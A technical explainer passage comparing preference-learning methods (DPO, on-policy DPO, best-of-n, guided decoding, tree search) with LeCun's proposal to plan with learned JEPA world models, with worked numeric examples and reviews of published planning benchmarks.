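Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. As in training a reward model, a pair gets less weight once its two answers are clearly in the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO needs only the policy and the frozen reference model, and it doesn't generate any answers during training.

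In the DPO paper's experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat PPO-based RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue. DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF, so these results suggest that developers can often reach that optimum, or get close, with a much simpler method.

This simplicity has a drawback, because the loss depends only on the two answers in each stored comparison. Suppose the policy initially gives each of them a probability of 10%. If training cuts the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%, the loss falls, because the preferred answer is now five times as probable as the rejected one. But the total probability of all other answers has risen from 80% to 94%, and the comparison contains no information about their quality. A method that generates answers during training can score what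 the policy currently produces.

### Why fresh answers help

PPO trains on answers that the policy has just written, while ordinary DPO trains on stored ones. Academic, industrial and open-source groups compared the two approaches in 2024, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that the comparisons consistently favoured fresh answers. But some of them are hard to interpret. For example, a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with PPO, which differ in both the training algorithm and the source of the answers.

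Swamy and colleagues trained models from the open Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. They compared two training methods, both using DPO. One version learned directly from stored human comparisons. For the other, they first trained a reward model on those comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. Both versions started from the same supervised model and took the same number of training steps.

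Training on fresh summaries raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, by 10 to 12 percentage points. The gain stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the comparisons. A round of training on fresh summaries also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human data.

This is surprising because the fresh summaries contain no new information about what people want. The reward model learned about preferences only from the stored comparisons, and an extra step can only lose information. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the two methods produce the same policy.

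Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. In their maze analogy, checking a route only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A separate reward model only has to judge the finished text, but the reward implied by a DPO policy is a sum over tokens, so the policy has to learn how good each possible next word is at every point. With limited data, a model may learn the simpler judgement correctly and then use it to work out how to write.

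Several results fit this account. Separate reward models predicted unseen human choices better than the rewards implied by DPO policies did. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which is what we would expect if judging summaries were easier than writing them.

The most direct test was to make writing and judging equally hard. Swamy and colleagues had models write two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, and the advantage of fresh answers shrank to about one point. In another test, they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a particular human summary. Judging then requires knowing the human summary, and a model that knows it can copy it. Fresh answers gave no advantage in this test.

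They present this as the explanation that best survived their tests, not as proven. The experiments cover one kind of task and fairly small models. If the explanation is right, fresh answers should help more on longer tasks that need planning, such as those done by agents.

### Fresh answers with fresh judgements

Fresh answers can help even more if someone also judges them. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed DPO in repeated rounds. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of answers, a judge compares them and the policy trains on the results.

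The analysis centers on coverage, which is how well the policy's own answers represent those that matter for the ideal policy. If the ideal policy often produces answers that the current one almost never does, most comparisons are uninformative. A large enough first batch still moves the policy somewhat closer to the ideal. The next batch then contains more of the relevant answers, so each comparison is more informative.

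In a simplified mathematical setting, the number of comparisons needed to get within an error of ε is roughly

stored answers: at least C/ε²

fresh answers: the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε)

C is larger when the starting policy has worse coverage, and R limits how far the ideal policy can be from the starting one. These expressions leave out constants and some smaller factors. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, they give 100,000 for stored answers and about 3,900 for fresh ones. With stored answers, poor coverage increases the data needed for every improvement in accuracy, but with fresh ones it mostly increases the data needed at the start.

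The figure for stored answers is a worst case, and the figure for fresh answers assumes that each round brings new labels that reflect people's true preferences. Collecting such labels from people takes time and money. If a model supplies the labels instead, the policy will converge on that model's preferences, including its mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that in their experiments on language models, DPO with fresh answers also outperformed DPO with stored ones and improved steadily from round to round.

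They also warn against the common shortcut of using each round's policy as the reference model for the next. If every round reaches its optimum with the same reward, K rounds have the same effect as dividing β by K. In the three-answer example, two rounds with β = 1 would raise the probability of C to 80% instead of 53%. After many rounds, almost all the probability would go to the single highest-scoring answer. Keeping the original reference model avoids this.

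LeCun's claim about feedback is therefore only partly right. Human judgements supply the information about what people want, and a model can learn a great deal from them without PPO or any other policy-gradient algorithm. But in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, the same judgements produced a clearly better model when it was also trained on its own scored answers. This kind of training is a central feature of reinforcement learning, even when the loss comes from DPO, and it seems harder to drop than the policy-gradient algorithm.

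### Choosing among finished answers

LeCun's other claim is about when to use the reward model. The simplest way to use it when someone asks a question is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so a developer can switch to a new reward model immediately.

The gain from each extra answer shrinks quickly as n grows. If the scores of a model's answers to a question follow a bell curve, the average score of the best of n answers rises as follows.

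| Answers generated | Average score of the best, in standard deviations above the mean | Tokens generated, at 300 per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 300 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1,200 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 4,800 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 19,200 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 76,800 |

Going from one answer to four uses 900 more tokens and raises the score by one standard deviation, while going from 64 to 256 uses 57,600 more and raises it by half a standard deviation. These gains are in the reward model's score, and overoptimisation can make true quality fall as the number of answers grows.

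Best-of-n is also unlikely to produce an answer that the model would almost never write. If only one answer in 10,000 contains the right idea, 64 attempts have a 0.6% chance of including such an answer. Training can make it common if it turns up often enough to earn a reward.

### Guiding an answer as the model writes it

Best-of-n wastes computation because it finishes every answer, including those that go wrong in the first sentence. A value function like the one PPO trains can catch such mistakes earlier, because it predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained a separate scorer as the value function. At each step, the system multiplies the model's probability for every possible next token by exp(value/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

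Suppose a model is about to name South Africa's president and gives "Jacob" a probability of 0.6, "Cyril" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. The value function predicts a final reward of 2 after "Cyril" and 0 otherwise. With β = 1, the weights are 0.6, 2.22 and 0.1, so the probability of "Cyril" rises to 76% and that of "Jacob" falls to 21%, without the system having to write out a complete wrong answer first.

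The same scorer can also choose between longer pieces of text. The model might write four versions of the next 30 tokens, keep the one the scorer rates highest and continue from there. For a 300-token answer, this generates 1,200 tokens, the same as best-of-4, but the system chooses ten times instead of once. Mudgal and colleagues found that guided decoding worked well on standard benchmarks. They could also combine scorers for different rewards, and use a scorer with a language model it hadn't been trained on.

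Tree search looks further ahead. In *Don't Throw Away Your Value Model* (2023), Jiacheng Liu and colleagues pointed out that developers usually discard PPO's value network after training. They used it to guide Monte Carlo tree search, best known from Go-playing programs. Before choosing each token, the search repeatedly follows a promising continuation, extends it and uses the value network to score the result. It then updates its estimates for every token on that path. After a fixed number of trials, it picks the next token it explored most often.

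Text found by search was better than text sampled directly from the same PPO-trained policy on four tasks, including avoiding toxic language and acting as a helpful chatbot. This supports LeCun's belief that planning can get more out of learned preferences. But it is weak evidence that planning can replace reinforcement learning, since that training produced both the policy and the value network.

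Guided decoding removes the step that changes the policy, but any guided method also depends on a value function, which predicts from the beginning of an answer how good the finished answer will be. Ordinary reward models judge complete answers and can be unreliable on unfinished ones. Developers usually train the value function by having a model finish many answers and fitting the function to predict their rewards, which is a standard part of reinforcement learning.

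### Paying once or paying for every question

Planning also takes computing every time someone asks a question, while a developer trains the model only once. Ouyang and colleagues put the computing used to train their largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning at 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 5.2 × 10²¹ calculations, compared with 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the supervised version.

A language model does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 300-token answer from a model with 175 billion parameters takes about 10¹⁴ calculations. Best-of-64 needs 63 extra answers to each question, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ calculations. Scoring the answers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, like InstructGPT's, adds only a few per cent. After about 780,000 questions, the extra answers have used as much computing as the whole reinforcement learning run, and a popular chatbot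 gets that many questions in well under a day.

For just 10,000 difficult problems, best-of-64 would take about 1% as much compute as the training run. The model can write the 64 answers in parallel, so the user needn't wait 64 times as long. Search makes most sense when questions are rare and a better answer is worth a lot, while training makes most sense for behaviour that every user needs, such as following instructions.

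Developers can also use search to produce training data. During training, Swamy and colleagues' policy generated 25 summaries of each post. Because it learned from the best and worst of these, it needed to generate only one after training. Developers can also train a model first and then search among its answers, as Jiacheng Liu and colleagues did.

Tree search that runs 20 trials before each token may need about 20 times as many network evaluations as ordinary text generation. It uses less computation than best-of-n only if the value function is accurate enough to rule out bad continuations early.

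### Planning before there are any words

These methods all search through text, which is not quite what LeCun has in mind. In the 2024 interview, he said that a developer can pass the reward model's gradient back into the system to improve its answers. A gradient shows how to change every number in a network's input to raise the score, so it is far more informative than the score alone. But text consists of separate tokens, so the word "Jacob" can't be adjusted slightly to bring it a little closer to "Cyril". Rafailov and colleagues note that this is why developers normally turn to reinforcement learning. It is also why best-of-n and tree search have to try one piece of text after another.

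According to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, LeCun would have the system represent the content of an answer in an internal variable, as a list of continuous numbers. The system would adjust those numbers until an objective function gave the planned answer a good score, and only then translate it into words. Each adjustment could use the full gradient, so planning might take far fewer attempts than it does with text. The results for best-of-n and guided decoding therefore don't settle whether LeCun is right about efficiency, but they show that his proposal depends on a representation in which small changes have predictable effects and an objective that can evaluate a plan before the system carries it out.

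## What is planning with a learned world model, and why is it proposed instead?

A system that plans with a learned world model uses the model to predict the outcomes of different actions, then picks the actions with the best predicted outcome. LeCun wants this to be the main way AI systems decide what to do. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he advised researchers to "Abandon Reinforcement Learning" in favour of model-predictive control, a planning method that engineers have used for decades. Researchers would then use reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, and only to adjust the world model or the critic, a network that estimates future costs.

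LeCun's view is more moderate than the slide suggests. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview of the same month, he said that reinforcement learning "should not be abandoned completely" but that its use should be minimised, because it needs so many trials. In his view, a system should first learn how the world works, mostly by observing it, and then plan. A plan can still fail because the world model predicted the wrong outcome or because the objective didn't measure what the designer wanted. LeCun thinks reinforcement learning should be reserved for correcting the world model or the objective while the system is in use.

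LeCun's quarrel is mainly with model-free reinforcement learning, including ordinary RLHF, since model-based methods often plan too.

### The parts of the system

LeCun described the full design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper that combines mostly existing ideas, which he does not claim to have originated. The table shows what each part does, using a self-driving car as the example.

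| Part | What it does | In a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns sensor readings into a representation of the current state | Estimates the positions and speeds of nearby cars |
| World model | Predicts the next state from the current state and an action | Predicts a skid if the car takes a bend too fast |
| Intrinsic cost | Gives each state a number that is higher for worse states, by a rule that training can't change | Rises sharply in a collision |
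| Critic | Learns to predict future intrinsic costs | Gives a high cost to following another car too closely |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions and searches for the cheapest | Tries out different steering and braking |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Records how the last few bends went |
| Configurator | Sets up the other parts for the task | Makes the next junction the current goal |

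The critic matters because the world model can predict only a short way ahead. Driving away from the last charging station adds no intrinsic cost in the next five seconds, but a trained critic can predict a high cost later because the battery is likely to go flat. The system trains the critic on past states from memory and the intrinsic cost that followed each one some time later. If the critic predicted a cost of 3 and the actual cost was 8, the squared error is 25, and training raises the prediction for similar states. LeCun notes that reinforcement learning methods train their critics in much the same way. PPO's value network does a similar job.

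Human feedback could enter the system through the critic. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the proposal, describes changes in the critic as the influence of culture, norms and other people. But in the 2022 paper, the critic learns from the intrinsic cost, not from people's comparisons.

### The planning loop

The procedure is as follows, where s is a state, a is an action and C(s) is the cost of a state:

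1. **Encode.** Turn the current observation into a state, s₀.
2. **Propose.** Choose a starting sequence of actions, a₀ to a₍T−1₎.
3. **Predict.** Apply the world model repeatedly: each next state is Pred(current state, action).
4. **Score.** Add up the predicted costs, C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s₍T₎).
5. **Refine.** Change the actions to lower the total, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until it stops falling or time runs out.
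6. **Act.** Carry out only the first action, or the first few.
7. **Replan.** Observe the result, store it in memory and return to step 1.

The refining step can use gradients. If the world model and the cost are both neural networks, one backward calculation shows how a small change to each action would alter the total cost. The real world provides no such gradient, so a system without a model has to try slightly different actions and see what happens. LeCun identifies this approach with policy-gradient methods and calls it slow and potentially dangerous. Testing a change to each of 100 numbers in a plan would take about 100 real trials, while a differentiable model gives all 100 slopes at once.

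Gradients work badly when costs jump, as they do when a robot's hand either touches an object or misses it. A common alternative is the cross-entropy method. It might sample 300 random action sequences, keep the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sample 300 new ones near those 30, and repeat. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) uses this method. It encodes the current observation and an observation of the goal, then scores each sequence by how close the final predicted state comes to the goal.

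A planner can also choose from a list of candidate plans. In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), an actor, which can be a language model, proposes several plans, a world model simulates their effects, and a critic picks the one with the best score. This resembles best-of-n, except that the critic scores each plan's predicted consequences.

### A worked example

Suppose a cart stands at position 0 on a straight track and has to reach position 4. It can move at most 2 units at a time. Its world model predicts that it will move exactly as far as instructed, but its motor is weak, so it moves only 80% as far.

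If the actor first proposes two moves of 1 unit each, the model predicts a final position of 2. With the goal at 4 and the cost defined as the squared distance between the final position and the goal, the plan has a cost of 4. The gradient of the cost with respect to each move is 2 × (2 − 4) = −4, so longer moves would lower the cost. A gradient step of size 0.25 adds 1 to each move, giving two moves of 2 units each and a predicted cost of zero.

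The cart carries out the first move, observes where it is and plans again. At that point, more than one plan would reach the goal in two moves. Adding up the cost of every predicted state, as in step 4, favours the plan that moves as fast as allowed.

| Position before the move | Instructed move | Predicted position | Actual position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 1.6 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
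| 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.84 | −0.16 |

If the cart had carried out the original two-move plan without replanning, it would have stopped at 3.2. Replanning brings it to 3.84 with the same faulty model, and each further move covers 80% of the remaining distance. This tolerance of errors is one of the main attractions of MPC. But replanning can't undo damage already done. If the motor were too strong and a cliff lay just beyond position 4, observing the overshoot wouldn't help.

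The first mismatch should also improve the model. Suppose the model predicts that the cart moves g times the instructed distance, with g = 1 at the start. It predicted a move of 2, but the cart moved 1.6, so the squared error is (2g − 1.6)², which is lowest at g = 0.8. With this correction, the instruction at position 3.2 would be to move 1, which would bring the cart to exactly 4.

But one observation can't show that this correction is right, because the cart might instead lose a fixed 0.4 units on every move. Under both explanations the second move ends at 3.2, so it doesn't distinguish them either. If the model wrongly assumed a fixed loss, the next planned move would be 1.2 units, and the cart would overshoot to 4.16. A test move of 1 unit would show which explanation is right, because the cart would travel 0.8 units under the first and 0.6 under the second. In the podcast interview,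 LeCun called this sort of exploration curiosity or play and recommended doing it where mistakes are harmless.

The mismatch should change the world model, not the critic, because the error was in the predicted position. If the cart had landed at 2 as predicted but its motor had overheated there, the critic would need correcting because it had failed to predict the cost. The observed position shows what went wrong and by how much, whereas a single reward would show only that the move went worse than expected. The system can therefore learn from the position by ordinary prediction, and very little of this correction resembles the reinforcement learning in RLHF.

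The system can adapt without changing its weights. *LeMémoire* (2026) describes a planner that stores the difference between each observed state and the state a default model predicted. Another network reads the whole memory and produces a summary that adjusts later predictions. The memory carries over from one task to the next in the same world, so a cart built this way could allow for its weak motor on the next trip.

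### Turning plans into habits

Planning is slow. A planner that refines 300 candidate sequences of five moves each over ten rounds makes 15,000 predictions before it acts, while a policy that reacts directly to the current state needs one pass through a network. LeCun calls the fast reaction Mode-1 and deliberate planning Mode-2, and proposes "compiling" Mode-2 into Mode-1.

The system plans in many situations and records the action it chose in each. It then trains a policy to reproduce those actions:

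loss = difference between the planner's action and the policy's action, in the same state

In the example, the planner moved 2 units when the goal was 4 away, 2 units when it was 2.4 away and 0.8 units when it was 0.8 away. From enough such pairs, a policy could learn to move the remaining distance, up to a limit of 2. The policy can then act without the planner or give it a good starting sequence to refine. This training is supervised, with the planner's moves as the targets, so it doesn't need a reward or further trials in the world.

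According to LeCun, an agent has a single configurable world model that can handle one demanding task at a time, but the agent can run several specialised policies at once. He compares this to people, who concentrate hard when learning to drive but can later talk while driving.

The policy also copies the planner's mistakes. A policy trained on the example above would keep stopping short, because the planner's model overestimated every move. The policy may also do badly in states the planner never visited. *LePlanner* (2026) presents a fast controller of this kind that refines its actions iteratively.

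### Predicting what matters

Planning can only be as good as the world model, and LeCun considers learning such a model the main obstacle to progress in AI. Predicting the next frame of a video pixel by pixel is much harder than predicting the next token of a text. A language model can give a probability to each of its about 50,000 tokens, but a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Most of the differences between those versions don't matter.

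A network that has to make a single prediction will blur the possible outcomes together. If a car is approaching a fork in the road and is equally likely to go left or right, the prediction with the lowest average squared error shows a faint car on both branches. LeCun said in the podcast interview that his colleagues at Meta had tried for about ten years to learn good representations by reconstructing images and video, and called the results "a complete failure". Those results are evidence about how well the representations work for tasks like recognising objects, but they don't rule out planning with a model that generates video.

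LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One encoder turns the present observation, x, into a representation, sₓ, and another turns the future observation, y, into a representation, s_y. A predictor then tries to get from one to the other:

prediction error = distance between s_y and Pred(sₓ, a, z)

Here a is the action taken and z is a hidden variable for whatever can't be known from the present. At the fork, z could be 0 for left and 1 for right. The encoders can keep the car's position and speed and drop the movement of the leaves beside the road, so the predictor doesn't have to predict where the leaves will be.

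Training both sides to agree can fail. If the encoders ignore their inputs and always output zeros, the predictor can output zeros too, and the prediction error will be zero. This is called collapse. It makes the representation useless because a clear road and a crash get the same one.

Contrastive methods prevent collapse by also showing the network pairs that don't belong together and pushing their representations apart. In the worst case, the number of such pairs needed grows exponentially with the size of the representation. LeCun therefore prefers regularisation, which adds terms to the training loss that penalise uninformative representations. His main example is VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation). Its variance term requires each number in the representation to vary across a batch of examples, its covariance term discourages different numbers from carrying the same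 information, and a third term keeps the prediction error low.

Suppose a batch contains four images, each showing a ball in a different corner of a square, so that its horizontal and vertical positions are each either 1 or −1. The network describes each image with two numbers, and the variance term requires each number to have a standard deviation of at least 1 across the batch.

| What the two numbers record | Standard deviations | Covariance | Result |
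|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 and 0 | 0 | Penalised for lack of variance |
| Horizontal position, twice | 1 and 1 | 1 | Penalised for repetition |
| Horizontal and vertical position | 1 and 1 | 0 | No penalty |

VICReg also maps the representations to longer lists of numbers and applies these penalties to those lists. The information in the hidden variable z must be limited too, because if z could hold as much as s_y, the predictor could copy the right answer from z and ignore the present. If z has only two possible values, it can distinguish left from right but can't describe the whole future.

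Other JEPAs use distillation, in which one encoder learns to match another that training doesn't adjust directly. This also prevents collapse, though LeCun acknowledges in his Harvard slides that researchers don't completely understand why.

Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that the representation contains what a planner needs. A wall clock changes predictably, so a network could represent the clock and leave out a cup that the robot has to pick up. LeCun suggests also training the network to predict variables known to matter for the intended tasks, though someone then has to choose those variables.

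The case for JEPA is also weaker for text. LeCun said in the podcast interview that language is already fairly abstract, so predicting words directly can be good enough.

### Does planning need less trial and error?

LeCun argues for planning partly because trial and error can take so many attempts. A self-driving system may need thousands of reinforcement learning trials to learn that taking a bend too fast can cause a crash, whereas a person can predict it. LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Those hours don't include the teenager's 17 years of earlier experience, which supports his argument because most of that experience taught the teenager how the world works rather than how to drive.

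Trial and error is much easier for chatbots, because a bad answer during training harms nobody and a reward model can score it without a person. LeCun's argument is strongest for robots and medical treatment, where real trials are slow or dangerous, and weaker for an agent that can practise in a safe copy of its environment.

LeCun also argues that observation is plentiful. He calculated that a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens had seen about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. With 2 million fibres in the optic nerves each carrying about 10 bytes per second, the child has received about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much. YouTube's users upload 16,000 hours of video every 30 minutes.

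A byte of video usually carries much less information than a byte of text, because one moment looks much like the next. LeCun accepts that language is more compressed, but argues that redundancy helps self-supervised learning by giving it more structure to discover. Ordinary video also doesn't record actions, which is a bigger problem for a planner. It shows that cars slow down before bends, but not how far a particular brake pedal has to move. The system needs some experience of its own to learn that, which is why LeCun says "mostly from observation" and allows for a little interaction. A system also can't learn which outcomes its users would prefer just by watching the world.

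One world model can also serve many goals, which is an advantage when goals change often and the physics stays the same. If the cart has to go to −3 instead of 4, the planner changes the target in its cost and uses the same model, including anything the model has learned about the weak motor. A policy trained only to reach 4 would need retraining.

But a policy can be trained to take the goal as an input. Instruction-following language models, which RLHF helped make possible, do this with each request. A planner is likely to do better when the goal is unlike any in the policy's training, provided its world model is accurate in the states that the goal leads to.

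Searching hard against a learned model also brings back overoptimisation. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the planner's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan that looks best will, on average, look about 3.2 points better than it is. A more thorough search will find plans with even larger errors. Frequent replanning limits the damage, but only if the first action leaves the system able to recover.

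Long tasks are even harder to plan. A ten-hour trip from New York to Paris contains 36 million milliseconds, and nobody could plan every muscle movement in advance. LeCun proposes a hierarchy of world models. The top level predicts only that going to the airport and catching a plane will lead to Paris. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal for the level below, which plans how to get a taxi, and so on down to individual movements. In the podcast interview, he said nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels, though he accepted that a language model could write the parts of the plan that people can put into words. The 2022 paper also leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals. The efficiency argument is therefore much better supported for short tasks than for long ones.

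### Do a language model's errors compound?

LeCun also argues that language models can't be made reliable by further tuning, because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error probability of e = 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. According to the Harvard slides, this can't be fixed without a major redesign.

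The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in the podcast interview, but the assumption about recovery matters even more. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability e at each token and, once wrong, returns to a correct line of reasoning with probability r at each token. In the long run, it is on track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time. With e = 1% and r = 5%, that is 83%, however long the answer becomes. The probability of being on track falls towards zero only if r = 0, and r is clearly not zero, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its own work.

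World models have the same weakness when they predict several steps ahead, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. The cart's model was wrong by 0.4 after one move and would have been wrong by 0.8 after two. MPC limits these errors by taking a new observation after each action. A language model gets the same benefit when it runs its program and reads the error messages. The important factor is how often a system can check itself against something reliable, which both kinds can do.

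The same slides listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things language models were not good for. This was a defensible description of many models in early 2024, but later results have overturned it for mathematics and much other reasoning. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). LeCun's formula would have given only about a 1 in 24 million chance of a correct proof,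 even if each line had just a one-in-a-million chance of an unrecoverable error.

LeCun also objected that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't do more for a harder question. But a model can do more computation in total by writing more tokens before it answers, as reasoning models do.

These results show that a system built around a language model can reason at a very high level, which LeCun had thought would take a very different design. They don't settle his claims about the physical world, because a proof checker gives immediate, exact feedback on each step, and a robot clearing a table gets nothing comparable.

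### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by James Manyika of Google for the journal *Daedalus*, he still holds that an intelligent system needs a world model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and that the system should choose its actions by optimisation.

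He now says that systems that generate many answers and pick the best are doing a "very primitive" form of search and are no longer pure language models. If that counts as search, successes that depend on search or checking partly support his view that search is essential. But they count against his claim that the search should take place in an abstract, continuous space rather than among tokens, because searching among tokens has worked far better than his 2024 lecture suggested it could.

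In the interview, he criticizes human feedback mainly for its limited coverage. Experts can write or rate answers to common questions, but the number of possible questions is unlimited, so covering rarer ones becomes "ridiculously expensive" and a model can still fail on an unusual version of something simple. A good world model could help a system work out answers to questions nobody had prepared it for. But tuned language models can also handle cases that experts didn't cover, as InstructGPT did.

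LeCun also wants systems to estimate how reliable their own predictions are, so they can test the uncertain ones. He gives the example of infants, who repeatedly drop toys from a high chair at about eight months old and are fascinated by a floating helium balloon. He doesn't think scaling up present methods will be enough, and expects progress to need a few more conceptual breakthroughs.

Manyika objected that any such search needs an objective, and that in science people often don't know in advance what they are looking for. LeCun answered that curiosity can guide a system towards experiments that improve its model. Curiosity could therefore help a planner predict better, but even a planner with perfect predictions would need another source of information about which outcomes people want.

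## How well does planning with learned world models work?

Systems that plan with learned world models can reach goals and handle surroundings they were never trained on, but so far researchers have shown this mainly on short physical tasks, such as steering a dot through a maze or moving a cup. Published tests also show that the usual way of scoring plans can lead the planner to choose badly even when the world model predicts accurately.

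### Planning against reinforcement learning

Sobal, Zhang, LeCun and colleagues (2025) compared planning with reinforcement learning in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They trained six methods on the same reward-free recordings of a simulated agent moving around, then tested how well each could steer the agent to a goal. One method, PLDM, planned with a JEPA world model, which predicts abstract representations instead of pixels. Four used reinforcement learning, mostly by treating a later point in a recording as the goal. The sixth, GCBC, imitated the recorded movements.

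In the first environment, a wall with one door separates two rooms. The agent has 200 steps to reach a goal in the other room. The table shows how often each method succeeded after training on 3 million recorded steps.

| | Good recordings | No recording passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP (reinforcement learning) | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL (reinforcement learning) | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL (reinforcement learning) | 93.6% | 22.0% |
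| CRL (reinforcement learning) | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC (imitation) | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM (planning) | 79.6% | 34.4% |

The planner did worst with plentiful, good recordings. Sobal and colleagues suggest this is because it learns only how the agent moves, so it gains little from seeing good routes. For the same reason, bad routes harm it less. When the recordings showed random wandering, the planner and HILP held up better than the other methods. With only a few thousand recorded steps, the planner still succeeded almost half the time, more often than any other method.

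HILP's results challenge the case for planning, because it handled most kinds of poor data without planning. It learns a representation in which the distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them, and then a policy that can move in any direction through that representation. PLDM's training does not require distances in its representation to be proportional to the number of steps.

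Planning had its clearest advantage in unfamiliar environments. The researchers trained all six methods on between 5 and 40 mazes and tested them on new ones. The planner did best, even after training on just five mazes, while the other methods failed. All six could solve a single maze they had trained on, so the difficulty came from the new layouts. The researchers also adapted the planner to a new task, escaping from a pursuer, just by reversing the sign of its cost so that it moved away from the other agent's position instead of towards it. It escaped more successfully than HILP, the only other method they could redirect in a similar way.

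These results support LeCun's claim that one world model can serve many purposes, but the planner took about 100 times as long to run as the other methods. The environments were also very simple. The reinforcement learning methods learned only from recordings, so the experiment doesn't compare planning with reinforcement learning that uses trial and error.

### A robot arm in a new laboratory

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested planning on real robots. They first trained an encoder with up to 1 billion parameters to predict the representations of hidden parts of video clips, using more than 1 million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, which included failures and had no rewards or task labels.

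The researchers tested the system on arms of the same type in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements. Octo had learned from over a million recordings, and the researchers then tuned it on the full dataset that their 62 hours came from. Each figure in the table comes from 20 attempts.

| | Octo (imitation) | V-JEPA 2 (planning) |
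|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With so few attempts, differences of about 15 points may be due to chance. The planner's advantage on most tasks involving a cup is much larger. But Octo learns by imitation, so these results don't show that planning beats reinforcement learning.

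People did much of the planning for the longer tasks. The system works towards a picture of the desired result, and for pick-and-place the researchers supplied three: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in its final position. They also decided that the system should switch to the second picture after 4 actions and to the third after another 10. In the timed comparison described below, the system planned only one action ahead. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

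Each action took 16 seconds to plan, so planning the 18 actions of a pick-and-place task took almost five minutes. Planning with Cosmos, a video-generating model, took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's preference for predicting abstract representations over generating video, at least when a planner has to test hundreds of possible actions.

### A small model that plans quickly

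*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small world model that makes a full plan in under a second. This is up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which plans with a large pretrained image encoder. The model has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours and represents each image with 192 numbers. Its training loss has two terms, whereas PLDM's has seven. One term penalises prediction errors, and the other prevents collapse by pushing the representations towards a bell curve with the same spread in every direction.

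In *Progress-JEPA*, Bai and Xiong (2026) collected published success rates for LeWorldModel and competing models on four simulated tasks. In Two-Room, the agent again has to get through a door. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must reach a target pose. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. Test conditions varied, so small differences in success rate mean little.

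| | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% |
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
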